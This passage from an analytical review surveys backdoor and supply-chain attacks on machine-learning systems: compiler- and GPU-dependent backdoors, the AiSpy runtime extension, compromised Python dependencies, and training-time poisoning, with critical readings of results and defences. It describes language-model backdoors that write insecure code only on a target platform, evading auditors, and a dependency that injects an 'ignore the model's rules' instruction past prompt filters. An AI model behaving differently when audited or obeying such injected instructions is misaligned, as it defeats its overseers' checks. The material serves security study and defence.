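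Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers on two hardware platforms, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, triggered pictures received the attacker's label about as often as expected by chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models no more suspicious than clean ones. The paper's abstract reports a 100 percent success rate after compilation, but in the detailed results, 20 of the 36 combinations reached exactly 100 percent and the lowest was 96.6 percent. On clean pictures, the original and compiled models' predictions matched more than 99.9 percent of the time.

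The attacker needs to know roughly how the victim will compile the model, although some of the backdoors also worked under compilers they were not built for. The attacker can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. A backdoor built for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.8 percent of the time there but stayed at chance level in the other five settings, so an auditor who compiled that model with TVM would have found nothing.

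### "Natural triggers" in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in models that nobody had prepared for an attack. They ran PyTorch's compiler on 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and reported natural triggers in 31.

The researchers searched for triggers by altering ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal. When the scores are that close, a discrepancy of a millionth can put the second answer first. If compilation flipped the label, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, continuing as long as at least 80 percent of the resulting pictures still flipped. They called the remaining pixels the trigger, a weaker sense of the word than when it refers to a sticker on a stop sign.

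The compiled model's answer therefore changed only on pictures for which no answer scored clearly highest in the original model. Chen and colleagues did not show that the pattern could be pasted onto any picture to produce an answer of the attacker's choice. The patterns are also large. In one example, 25,373 pixels could vary freely, about half of a picture of the usual 224 by 224. Someone able to craft an input this carefully could probably use an ordinary adversarial input instead, which would produce a wrong answer both before and after compilation.

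The finding rules out decision equivalence for those 31 models, and the 80 percent threshold shows that the disagreements cover whole families of pictures rather than isolated cases. The search found nothing for the other 69 models, but that doesn't prove that their compiled versions always agree with the originals. Still, 31 in 100 overstates the danger, and the result on deliberately prepared models is more worrying.

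### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Hardware can play the same role as the compiler, because different chips group sums differently. Möller and colleagues built image models that give a chosen picture one label on one NVIDIA GPU and a different label on another. They adjusted the weights until two labels were nearly tied for that picture, then tried many small variations until the two GPUs produced different labels. Each variation either reordered the weights in a way that leaves the mathematics unchanged or flipped five bits in them.

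This worked more than 94 percent of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs. The exception was an A100 paired with the same chip running in a mode that divides it among several users. The two gave bit-for-bit identical results on one of the three models, so it could not work there, but it did work on the other two. Making a single GPU misclassify the picture while all the others got it right was harder, with success rates between 64 and 99 percent.

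The attacker has to choose the image in advance. The attack worked for a few images per model, but it was ineffective with five. It suits an attacker who needs one particular image to get past a system and expects investigators to rerun that image on a different machine.

*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no special input, so every user of the target platform would be exposed. The researchers trained some layers of a language model to enlarge the tiny differences between platforms into a clear internal signal, and later layers to act on it. In one test, the model began each answer with an invisible character to indicate the platform, and the character was correct 92 to 99 percent of the time. In another, the model wrote code with security flaws in 49.0 percent of tasks on an A100, the target, and in 15.7 percent on an H200, which stood in for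 the auditor's machine. The tasks were difficult, and the model produced flawed code on 11.8 percent of them even before this training.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to that of Chen and colleagues. It requires both a trigger word in the prompt and an optimised way of running the model. With only one of these, the model behaves normally. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the attack on seven language models with PyTorch's compiler, with a technique that records and replays GPU commands, and with quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. The average success rate ranged from 61.7 to 95.4 percent depending on the optimisation. The researchers' defences reduced it to 2 percent or less.

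These attacks rely on exact rounding behaviour, which makes them fragile. One step of additional training on clean data removed at least 94 percent of the backdoors that Möller and colleagues had built. In Loose and colleagues' experiments, switching to 32-bit arithmetic or deleting the smallest tenth of the weights almost completely destroyed the platform signal. Higher precision does not always prevent these attacks, however, because Möller and colleagues built working backdoors in models that were 32-bit from the start. The signal in the language model probably broke because the rounding changed in a way the attacker hadn't planned for. An attacker who expected the change might plan for it, but Loose and colleagues did not test this.

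The attack by Chen and colleagues was more resistant to fine-tuning, which reduced its success rate on three models to 24, 18 and 5 percent. The rates for clean models were about 10, 10 and 1 percent.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation checks a compiler's output without trusting the compiler. A separate tool converts the program before and after compilation into logical formulas, and an automated solver checks whether the compiled version can behave in a way that the original does not allow. Such tools exist for conventional compilers and for some neural-network compilers.

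Floating-point arithmetic can make it much slower to prove that two programs are equivalent. *Axon* (2026) describes a tool that searches for faster versions of tensor programs. To prove that two operations in one small program can swap places, the solver took 0.15 seconds with exact real numbers and 247.75 seconds with floating-point numbers. The tool therefore proves equivalence over the real numbers and tests the rounding on random inputs.

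Trying to prove that the original and compiled models are the same function over the real numbers would expose ImpNet, provided that the proof covered the whole path to the program that runs, because the switch ImpNet adds changes the function. It would miss the attack by Chen and colleagues, whose backdoor is in the rounding. A proof over the real numbers leaves rounding out, and without rounding the two models are the same function.

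*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rounding directly with a checker that compares two compiled GPU routines. When it can, the checker confirms that both add their terms in an equivalent order and so return identical bits. It sometimes fails to recognise routines that agree, but by design it should never approve a pair that doesn't. An auditor could in principle use such a tool to establish that the deployed routines match the audited ones. However, the checker works on GPU assembly code, which NVIDIA's software must still translate into the chip's own instructions, and this translation may regroup a sum. The driver sometimes does this translation when the program loads, so even a driver update can change the result.

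### Compilers with proofs

A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, is the best-known example, and its proof covers floating-point arithmetic. A verified compiler for neural networks would rule out both ImpNet and the rounding attack if its proof covered exact results and extended down to the chip.

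No such compiler exists for the full path from a PyTorch model to a GPU. Researchers have verified parts of it, including some translations of tensor programs and the meaning of GPU assembly code. Yang and colleagues say the main drawback is the effort of writing the proofs. Preserving rounding also restricts the regrouping of operations that makes GPUs fast. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing the order of addition reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent, though in their own tests 19 of 27 routines with a fixed order came within 10 percent of the unrestricted speed. Clifford and colleagues raise a concern similar to Thompson's, that the software used to check these proofs must also be compiled.

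### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a method for detecting Thompson's trick, called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler that is unrelated to the suspect one. The tester first uses the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code. The result contains different machine code from the suspect's binary but should behave the same way. The tester then uses this result to compile the suspect's source code again. If the suspect's binary is a faithful build of its own source code, the new binary should match it bit for bit. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains the same trick.

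The method requires source code and a build process that always produces the same output. Outsiders can't apply it to TensorRT's compiler, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source. TVM and PyTorch's compiler are written largely in C++ and Python, so a tester would first have to test the compilers and interpreters used to build them.

A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source, which could itself be malicious. If a contributor had added ImpNet to the compiler's public source code, an infected binary would pass. The check also wouldn't stop the attack by Chen and colleagues, which uses the compiler exactly as its developers published it.

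### Testing the program that will run

The simplest defense is to audit the compiled program, on the hardware where it will run, instead of the source model. This would remove much of the advantage of the rounding attacks. Ordinary security tests on the target A100 would reveal the flawed code from the model by Loose and colleagues. The backdoor in the models of Chen and colleagues is active after compilation, so a detector testing the compiled models has a chance of finding it.

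But some detectors reconstruct a trigger by following the model's gradients, which compiled programs usually lack. Others need only the program's outputs, so an auditor could still use them, but they are unlikely to find ImpNet's 300-bit trigger or the single picture that Möller and colleagues' attacker chooses. Comparing the compiled program's outputs with the original model's would probably miss these triggers too, and the auditor would have to decide how much numerical difference to tolerate.

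The results also apply only to the combination the auditor tested, because a new compiler version, a different GPU or even a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can change the rounding. In the experiments by Möller and colleagues, changing the batch size left some backdoors fully effective and disabled others. To keep the results valid, an operator has to repeat the audit after every such change, and even then the audit doesn't cover extensions that the runtime loads later.

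For safety-critical systems, Clifford and colleagues recommend rejecting both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. That would exclude much of the software in use today, including TensorRT. It would make an attack like ImpNet harder to hide, but would not stop someone from publishing a model that an uncompromised, open-source compiler turns into a backdoored one. Fine-tuning the model before compiling it requires few resources and removes much of that risk, at least until attackers design models to withstand it.

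## Tampering inside the runtime during inference

Even if the compiled program has passed an audit, a malicious extension that the runtime loads later can make a clean model give wrong answers. The extension reads the tensors during inference and acts only when they meet a condition the attacker chose.

With a backdoor in the weights or the compiled program, the attacker fixes the program's behavior before the first input arrives. The program in effect computes y = g(x), so on a given machine the same picture gets the same answer every time. Code inside the runtime can also read the network's internal activations, h, and keep a record, s, of what came before. The output for the picture at time t is then y_t = g(x_t, h_t, s_t). Such code could wait until after the first ten thousand frames to act, or act only when a pedestrian has been in view for three frames in a row. A test on a few hundred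 unrelated pictures would probably trigger neither rule, and an investigator who reran a misread picture on the infected machine might get the right answer.

### One wrong decision, three ways to cause it

Suppose a car's model classifies what is ahead as either "pedestrian" or "clear road", with logits of 2.1 and 1.4. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of about 67 and 33 percent. If malicious code adds 1.0 to the second logit, raising it to 2.4, the probabilities become about 43 and 57 percent, and the car's software treats the road as clear. Adding c to one logit multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by e^c, so adding more than 0.7, the original gap between the logits, reverses the decision.

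The attacker can cause the same reversal by changing the input or the weights, but only through the network's own arithmetic. Suppose the last layer computes the "clear road" logit as w·h + 0.4, where h is an internal value that rises as the picture looks more like empty road. With w = 2 and h = 0.5, the logit is 1.4.

- **Input:** the code alters pixels until h reaches 1.0. The logit is now 2 × 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, provided the change leaves the "pedestrian" logit at 2.1.
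- **Weight:** the code changes w from 2 to 4. The logit is now 4 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.4. In 32-bit floating point, 2 and 4 differ by a single bit.

Changes to the input picture or the weights are harder to control than changes to the output. Finding the right pixels to change requires a search, because most changes to a picture affect many internal values at once. A changed weight affects the processing of every picture until the compromised code restores the original value.

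Rerunning the saved camera frame on a clean machine can't tell these three cases apart. To find out what the code changed, an investigator needs records from inside the system:

| Change | Record needed | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The tensor that entered the network | It differs from the saved frame after normal preprocessing |
| Weight | The weights in the accelerator's memory at that moment | w is 4 in memory but 2 in the model file |
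| Output | The last layer's input, and the logits the application received | The layer's arithmetic gives 1.4, but the application received 2.4 |

Few operators are likely to keep such records for every frame. The malicious extension may be able to falsify them if the recorder runs in the same process.

### The AiSpy threat model

Rahaman and colleagues call their malicious extension AiSpy. In their threat model, the attacker publishes an extension or takes over an existing one. They give the example of a package called "onnx-accelerator", which users would install to make their models run faster. The extension has only the user's ordinary rights. The attacker knows the runtime's public source code but nothing beforehand about the victim's model. Once loaded, the extension can read the number and size of the layers it can access, and the tensors that pass through them.

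AiSpy has one way of observing and three ways of acting, which the researchers call primitives. It observes by reading tensors between operations, including preprocessed inputs, activations and weights. Without this information, the extension could only do indiscriminate damage.

The first action primitive adds the attacker's computations to the model's graph. These can be explicit rules, such as comparing two numbers, or tiny neural networks that recognise a pattern, and they run on the same accelerator as the model. The second overwrites a tensor directly in memory. The third, persistence, keeps information from one batch of inputs to the next. It can also write changes into weights that the victim later saves, so the effect outlasts the extension.

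In the pedestrian example, a tiny network could check each frame for a particular sign, and a stored counter could track how many frames in a row contain it. After three, an in-place write could replace 1.4 with 2.4.

AiSpy relies on persistence mainly when it attacks training. The inference attacks that Rahaman and colleagues tested use a simpler gate, which checks the current input and returns 1 (act) or 0 (do nothing). They therefore behave much like the backdoor that a tampered compiler adds, except that their code sits in the runtime. Retraining the model or scanning its weights is just as useless against them.

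### How much each interface delivers

By Rahaman and colleagues' account, an extension's reach depends heavily on the runtime and on whether the model is training or answering.

| Interface | What it delivers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, training | Weights and gradients, which an extension can read and overwrite between training steps | Gradients exist only during training |
| ONNX Runtime, inference | The tensors in the part of the graph that the runtime assigns to the extension | Other providers may run the rest |
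| PyTorch | Inputs and outputs of the layers where the code attaches hooks, plus gradients in training | The code must attach a hook at each point it wants to read |
| TensorRT | The input tensors that a plugin declares | The engine must contain the plugin |

During inference, ONNX Runtime loses the advantage it has in training, where it turns gradients into named outputs of the training graph that an extension can easily find.

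Even TensorRT's interface gives an attacker enough access to change the output. The fuller version of AiSpy's TensorRT plugin declares two inputs, the logits and the activations of the next-to-last layer. It can recognise a trigger in the activations and change the logits in response. However, a TensorRT plugin runs only if the model's graph calls it, so besides installing the library, the attacker must either influence how the victim builds the engine or supply a finished one.

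### The inference attacks and their results

In one attack, AiSpy makes a classifier mislabel only a particular group of inputs, such as green cars. The attacker first trains a small detector for the group. During inference, the extension runs the detector on each picture and, if it finds a match, lowers the logit of the correct answer and raises the logit of the answer the attacker chose. Rahaman and colleagues formed the groups by sorting pictures into 40 clusters of similar images. They tested three common image classifiers on three benchmarks: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

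Between 98.8 and 100 percent of the targeted pictures received the attacker's label, and the damage to the rest was between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. (The paper's text claims success above 99 percent throughout, which its own table contradicts slightly.)

A second attack responds to a trigger that someone adds to the picture. Its detector was a single-layer network trained on only 50 pictures containing the trigger. It found 96 to 98 percent of triggers, but also raised false alarms on 1.0 to 3.1 percent of clean pictures. If the rate were the same for camera frames as for these benchmark pictures, a camera taking 30 frames a second would cause a false alarm every one to three seconds. Each one could produce a wrong answer that the attacker didn't want and the operator might notice. A stricter threshold, or requiring several detections in a row, would reduce false alarms but miss more real triggers.

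How much to add to the logit is a separate choice. One option is a fixed amount. Another is to add only as much as the decision requires:

b = max(0, m + δ − ℓ),

where ℓ is the logit of the attacker's answer, m is the highest of the other logits and δ is a small margin. In the pedestrian example, ℓ is 1.4 and m is 2.1, so a margin of 0.3 gives b = 1.0, the amount used above. The sample code for the fuller TensorRT plugin is much cruder. It adds 20 to the chosen answer and subtracts 10 from every other. The car's logits would become −7.9 for "pedestrian" and 21.4 for "clear road", a near-certainty that an operator who monitors the model's confidence might find suspicious.

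On a small classifier that ran in TensorRT at 16-bit precision, the plugin succeeded on 94.3 percent of pictures containing a trigger, which was a visible square, circle or checkerboard. The model's top answer stayed the same 99.1 percent of the time, presumably on pictures without a trigger. In a comparison test, flipping bits in the weights of an exported model succeeded only 72.5 percent of the time and preserved 91.4 percent of top answers, as one would expect, since a model is harder to control through its weights. Flipping bits in the weights also changes the stored file, so a checksum would detect it.

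The paper's abstract describes AiSpy's overhead as negligible, but its results show that logit tampering during inference adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds per image. At 30 frames a second, the attack would use 6 to 15 percent of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame. The operator of a web service might never notice the delay, but a carmaker might, because it has to guarantee response times.

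Another prototype steals data instead of changing answers. It replaces one step in a block of a language model with a malicious routine that has the same name and settings as one Microsoft supplies. The replacement returns exactly the right result, but first copies the block's internal activations from the GPU to the computer's main memory. It copies 384 kilobytes per request, or 39.3 megabytes a second at 100 requests a second. Rahaman and colleagues call this a leakage rate, but the data is still on the victim's machine, and the attacker has to get it out without triggering network monitoring. TensorRT also merged the genuine routine with neighbouring operations but could not merge the malicious one, a difference an auditor could look for.

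All of these results come from prototypes that the researchers ran on their own machines, mostly on small image classifiers. They show that an extension can do this in real runtimes, but give little evidence of how reliably it would work in a product where the attacker doesn't control the cameras, preprocessing or software versions.

### A compromised Python dependency

An attacker can also tamper with inference without registering an extension. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes attacks that weaken a model through an ordinary Python package that the application depends on. Attackers may have many such packages to choose from. The paper counts 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, compared with 14 for requests, a popular networking library.

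Any Python package can replace functions and values that belong to another package in the same program. In a harmless demonstration, Gao and colleagues made a dependency change PyTorch's value of π to 3.0, which the application then read. A function in a compromised package can also access the local variables of the application code that calls it. The narrow scope of PyTorch's hooks therefore offers little protection, because malicious Python code can bypass them.

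Gao and colleagues sketch attacks on every stage of inference. For an image model, the dependency replaces the function that runs the model with one that returns the attacker's answer if a few pixels have secret values. For a language model, the dependency adds an instruction to the prompt, just before the software splits the text into tokens, to ignore the model's rules if the user mentions a magic word. A filter that has already checked the user's prompt doesn't catch the addition.

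Another attack exploits the way software shrinks pictures. If the software keeps only some of the pixels, an attacker can prepare a large picture that looks harmless to a person but becomes a different picture when shrunk. Averaging the pixels in each area prevents this. The compromised dependency makes the framework's setting for area averaging select the unsafe method, so the application's code still appears to request the safe one. The dependency makes this change once, when the program starts, and reads no tensors. The weakness then remains for the attacker to exploit later with a prepared picture.

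An attacker with the same access can disable defences. Many services send each prompt to a separate program that checks whether it is malicious. The dependency can replace the copy sent to that program with a harmless prompt before the software encrypts the request. Other services look for model theft by monitoring for queries whose top two answers have almost equal probabilities. A modified softmax function can widen the gap between those probabilities without changing which answer comes first.

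Stealing the weights themselves would be slow. Gao and colleagues calculate that an image generator could hide 24 kilobytes of weights in the lowest bits of a 256-by-256-pixel picture. At that rate, stealing a model with 7 billion two-byte weights would take about 570,000 pictures.

The paper illustrates these attacks with short code samples but gives no measured success rates. The samples are good evidence that Python permits this kind of interference. It is not known how often each attack would survive a framework update or work against a particular commercial service.

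### What the detection tests measured

Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware analysis tools on AiSpy's files. Two of them found nothing: ClamAV, which had more than 3.6 million signatures, and LOKI, which scans for known signs of an intrusion. The other three reported only generic features, such as the ability to search for files and start processes, or traces of a common packaging tool. Much ordinary software has these features, so they are not evidence of malice.

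Scanners of this kind mostly compare a program with patterns taken from malware that analysts have already studied. None of the public rules that the researchers surveyed, including more than 12,500 for the YARA scanner, described a malicious graph optimiser or execution provider, so the scanners had nothing to match. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the test exposes a gap in what the tools cover and doesn't measure how well they catch what they were built to catch. Someone could now write a rule for AiSpy, although an attacker could alter the code to avoid it.

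The researchers then tried to detect AiSpy from the model's behaviour. For every layer, they recorded the running time and the activations' mean, spread, share of zeros and entropy (a measure of how varied they are). They collected 150 recordings with an attack under way and 150 without, and trained a standard classifier to tell them apart. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal run, was 0.492. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

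This is a fair result against that particular detector, but it doesn't prove that AiSpy is undetectable. With 150 recordings of each kind, chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.07 either way, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The summaries are also coarse. If code changes a logit after the last layer finishes, every earlier activation is correct, so no summary of those activations can reveal the change, but recomputing the last layer would.

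Two existing backdoor detectors, BBCaL and STRIP, did little better against the trigger attack. Both look for unusual patterns in a model's answers, such as how its uncertainty changes when the input changes. BBCaL scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and STRIP between 0.58 and 0.62. Rahaman and colleagues argue that such methods fail because the tampering happens outside the model.

Rahaman and colleagues accept that an operator could find the TensorRT plugin more directly, by inspecting the library files, the engine and the code that starts them. They also suggest counting data transfers between the GPU and the host, and rerunning sampled steps on independent software. They didn't test these checks against AiSpy. Checking is difficult partly because there is no standard optimised graph to compare with, since the graph that runs depends on the runtime version, the settings and the chip.

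Comparing a framework function with a trusted copy inside the same Python process is less promising. Gao and colleagues note that the compromised package could overwrite the comparison too. They consider a separate monitoring process possible but too complicated. They recommend searching the source code of all dependencies for code that modifies other dependencies, and moving security-critical applications to compiled languages. Compiled languages would prevent the easiest forms of tampering but would not isolate native extensions from the rest of their process.

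### Whether projects discuss the risk

If scanners don't recognise this kind of code, detection depends largely on whether package maintainers are looking for it. Gao and colleagues collected 549,635 issues and proposed changes from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub, as of 31 October 2024. One language model selected discussions that might concern any of 20 safeguards against supply-chain attacks, and a stronger one classified them. On a sample of 200 that two researchers checked by hand, the method found 97.8 percent of the relevant discussions, but about a fifth of those it flagged weren't relevant.

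The most basic frameworks had some of the lowest shares of such discussions: 1.4 percent for PyTorch, 1.8 percent for TensorFlow and 0.9 percent for Keras. Projects built on top of them often had higher shares, such as 4.3 percent for PyTorch Lightning. The 50 most popular Linux-related projects showed a similar range, so machine learning developers don't stand out as careless. Gao and colleagues argue that they need to be more careful than developers in other fields, because machine learning models add weaknesses of their own.

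The most widely discussed safeguard was fixing the exact version of each dependency, which 21 projects had discussed at least ten times. Most of the discussions the researchers read were about keeping results reproducible. Only six projects had discussed isolating code that often, and no project had reached ten discussions of registering similar package names before an attacker can. PyTorch's placeholder for torchtriton was a measure of this kind.

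These percentages are a rough measure of awareness, because a framework with over 100,000 discussions will have many about ordinary bugs, and maintainers often handle serious vulnerabilities in private. The decisions on proposed changes are perhaps more informative. PyTorch accepted 64 percent of the security-related changes that reached a decision, compared with 84 percent for Transformers. Two of the rejected changes would have made PyTorch's dependence on other packages optional, with the stated aim of reducing the risk of a supply-chain attack. A maintainer replied to one of them that the package was small and that many users needed it anyway.

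## Tampering during training

Removing a malicious extension ends its attacks during inference, because the model's weights were correct all along. An extension that tampers with training can leave its effect in the weights, in which case the model will still misbehave after the operator deletes the extension and moves the model to a clean machine.

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and updates every weight by the rule

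w ← w − η·g,

where g is the gradient for that weight and η is the learning rate. If w is 0.500, η is 0.1 and g is 0.2, the new weight is 0.480. If malicious code multiplies g by 5 before the update, the new weight is 0.400, and every later step starts from there.

A checksum cannot detect tampering during training, because the operator computes it after training, when the weights are already wrong, and has no correct version to compare them with. The model's structure does not reveal the tampering either. When Rahaman and colleagues exported a clean image classifier and one they had attacked during training, both had 49 operations and a file size of 42.65 megabytes.

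### Amplifying a poisoned picture

Attackers usually train a backdoor into a model by poisoning its data with pictures that contain the trigger and carry a false label. Rahaman and colleagues report that this requires poisoning 5 to 10 percent of the training set, while someone who contributes to open datasets typically controls less than 0.1 percent. Their extension, AiSpy, compensates for this shortfall by making the model learn far more from a poisoned picture, supplied by a partner outside the runtime, than from any other picture.

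The extension first has to recognise the picture. After adding the trigger, the partner adds a faint noise pattern, c, across the whole image. Both sides generate this pattern from a secret number they agreed on beforehand. For each picture X in a batch, the extension computes

ρ = ⟨X, c⟩ / ‖c‖²,

which means multiplying each pixel by the matching number in the pattern, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the pattern's squares. Take a pattern of four numbers, +1, −1, +1, −1, and a picture with pixels 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4. The products cancel and ρ is 0. If the partner adds 0.05 times the pattern, the pixels become 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, and ρ is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05.

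The mark covers every pixel, so it survives the cropping and colour changes that training software applies to pictures. The extension detected 92 to 96 percent of marked pictures after such changes, but only 13 to 16 percent when the mark was in the pixels' lowest bits.

The accuracy figures for this test also imply that the extension wrongly flagged about 1 percent of clean pictures. At that rate, it would flag more than 400 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. With 200 replays for each, a batch of 128 pictures would grow by more than 200 on average, and the operator would probably notice the slowdown. A working attack would need a stricter threshold, but the extension might then miss the one picture the attack depends on.

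After the extension finds the picture, it subtracts the noise pattern so that the model learns the trigger and not the noise. It then inserts the picture into the next 200 batches and multiplies their gradients by 5. A larger factor would make the gradients larger than any from clean data, which a monitor could detect.

The paper multiplies these numbers to get an effective poisoning rate:

0.02% × 200 × 5 = 20%.

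The 20 percent is only a rule of thumb, because the paper's pseudocode applies the factor of 5 to the whole batch, including its clean pictures. The paper also calls 0.02 percent the single-sample case, but 0.02 percent of CIFAR-10 is ten pictures. One picture is 0.002 percent, which would give an effective rate of 2 percent with the same settings. AiSpy is designed to correct for this by counting the marked pictures in the first pass through the data and setting the number of replays accordingly. For one picture in CIFAR-10, that would be 2,000 replays, but the description of the experiments gives 200. It is therefore unclear whether the headline result comes from one picture or ten, though either is far fewer than ordinary poisoning needs.

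### Results, and how the data filters fared

Rahaman and colleagues amplified two existing attacks. BadNet uses a white square as its trigger, and WaNet uses a slight warping of the whole picture that people can't see. The table shows the share of triggered test pictures that received the attacker's label when the paper reports a single poisoned sample:

| Training set | BadNet alone | BadNet amplified | WaNet alone | WaNet amplified |
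|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Two other network designs gave amplified rates between 90 and 97 percent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 2 percentage points. The attack also worked in ONNX Runtime's training mode, with almost identical results. This was not an independent replication, because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same data and random seed.

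The researchers then ran two filters, SPECTRE and TED, that try to find poisoned examples in a training set. These are their detection rates for BadNet pictures:

| Poisoned share | CIFAR-10: SPECTRE / TED | CIFAR-100: SPECTRE / TED | ImageNet: SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% / 100% | 96% / 98% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 96% / 98% | 90% / 96% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% |
| One sample | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |

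Filters like these miss a single poisoned picture because they rely on poisoned examples forming a distinct group. This normally does little harm, since BadNet at 0.5 percent succeeded less than 1 percent of the time by itself, but with amplification it succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time.

Tests on the finished models also failed to detect the amplified WaNet backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, flagged none of the models. But WaNet's developers designed it to evade such tests, and Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that amplification would hide a BadNet backdoor from these tests.

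### What the attack requires

The partner has to get the marked picture into the victim's training data, share the secret with the extension, and later show the trigger to the deployed model. The runtime has to give the extension access to gradients, as ONNX Runtime's training mode does. A company that trains only on its own photographs would be much harder to attack this way.

An extension with this much access could make poisoned pictures itself, so it doesn't need a partner. With a partner, though, the extension works with any trigger and doesn't contain it. This gives limited protection, because a defender who extracted the secret from the extension could search the training data for the marked picture and see the trigger there, if the operator had kept the data.

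Rahaman and colleagues also tested attacks that the extension carries out alone. In one, it changes the labels of a chosen group of pictures during the last two passes through the data. The trained network then gave between 96 and 100 percent of that group the attacker's label. A version that ran entirely in ONNX Runtime and retrained only the network's last layer reached 69 percent.

Another attack adds random noise to the gradients late in training to make the finished model slightly worse. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, which an operator might blame on poorly chosen settings. The paper's formula and settings suggest that the noise was roughly ten or more times the gradients' normal spread when the attack began. An operator who logged the gradients should see that, although the paper describes the noise as indistinguishable from natural variation.

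### Theft of training settings

The same access lets an extension steal the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and batch size, which companies often keep secret. AiSpy encodes them as 14 bits and hides each bit in tiny changes to 1,024 weights. Anyone with the secret key can read them from the published model, and Rahaman and colleagues recovered every bit in 57 runs on five language models. If the company offers only a paid interface, the extension trains the model to answer odd questions with code words. For example, when asked which word followed "the morning light" in a notebook entry, the model answers "willow", which stands for a learning rate of 0.00001. Nine queries recovered all the settings. Trying all 2,496 combinations instead would take about 20 days on two GPUs for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper probably overstates the value of the stolen settings,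 because it compares them with settings picked at random. In the most extreme case, the random settings made the model far worse than before training, and a competent rival would not have kept them.

### Earlier attacks on the training process

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. The malicious code makes a copy of each batch, adds the trigger, changes the labels and computes a second loss on the result. It then returns a mixture,

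ℓ = α₀·ℓ_main + α₁·ℓ_backdoor,

and the unmodified training software teaches the model both tasks. An optional third term trains the model to evade a particular defence.

The attacker can't choose α₀ and α₁ in advance, because the right balance depends on the model and data. The code therefore computes both gradients during training and picks positive weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the main task and 3 for the backdoor. The code minimises α₀² + 9α₁², which gives α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1. A small step along the combined gradient then reduces both losses at the same rate, whereas equal weights would reduce the backdoor loss faster.

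With this method, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built backdoors triggered by a single pixel and a face-counting model that secretly recognises particular people. They also made a model rate every review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker didn't have to alter any input. They found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Someone reading the source code could still find the attack.

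An attacker can also damage a model by changing only the order of the training examples. Training normally shuffles them so that each batch roughly represents the whole set. If the software showed a model all the stop signs first and all the yield signs last, the later steps could undo much of what the model had learned about stop signs. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) compares several harmful orders. The worst reduced accuracy from about 90 percent to under 11 percent, while the mildest lowered it by less than 2 percentage points. Every picture and label was genuine, so an audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong.

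Software usually shuffles training examples with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers. An attacker who controls the generator could therefore choose the order of the examples. The generator's numbers often set the model's initial weights as well. According to *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), earlier attacks on randomness made models perform worse on chosen classes. The paper also presents RNGGuard, a system for securing the sources of randomness in machine learning frameworks.

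Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a safety certificate rather than the training itself. The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, in which a tester adds random noise to many copies of an input and counts how often the model gives the same answer. In a simple form, it guarantees that no change to the input smaller than the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where σ is the noise level, p is the share of copies that agree (in practice, a cautious estimate) and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5, agreement of 84 percent gives a radius of about 0.5, and 97.7 percent gives about 1.0. If the random number generator secretly produces weaker noise, more copies agree and the certified radius is too large.

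Dahiya and colleagues modified a random number generator to make certificates overstate or understate a model's robustness by up to 81 times. The randomness tests that the US standards agency NIST suggests did not detect the modification. The attack did not affect the model's weights, so repeating the certification with a trusted generator would expose the fraud.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What can remain afterwards |
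|---|---|---|
| AiSpy's amplification | At least one training picture, plus the batches and gradients | A backdoor in the weights |
| Blind backdoor | The code that computes the loss | A backdoor in the weights |
| Reordered data | The order of the examples | A less accurate model |
| Compromised randomness | The supposedly random numbers | Weaker performance on some classes, or a false certificate |

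### Cleaning up on a separate machine

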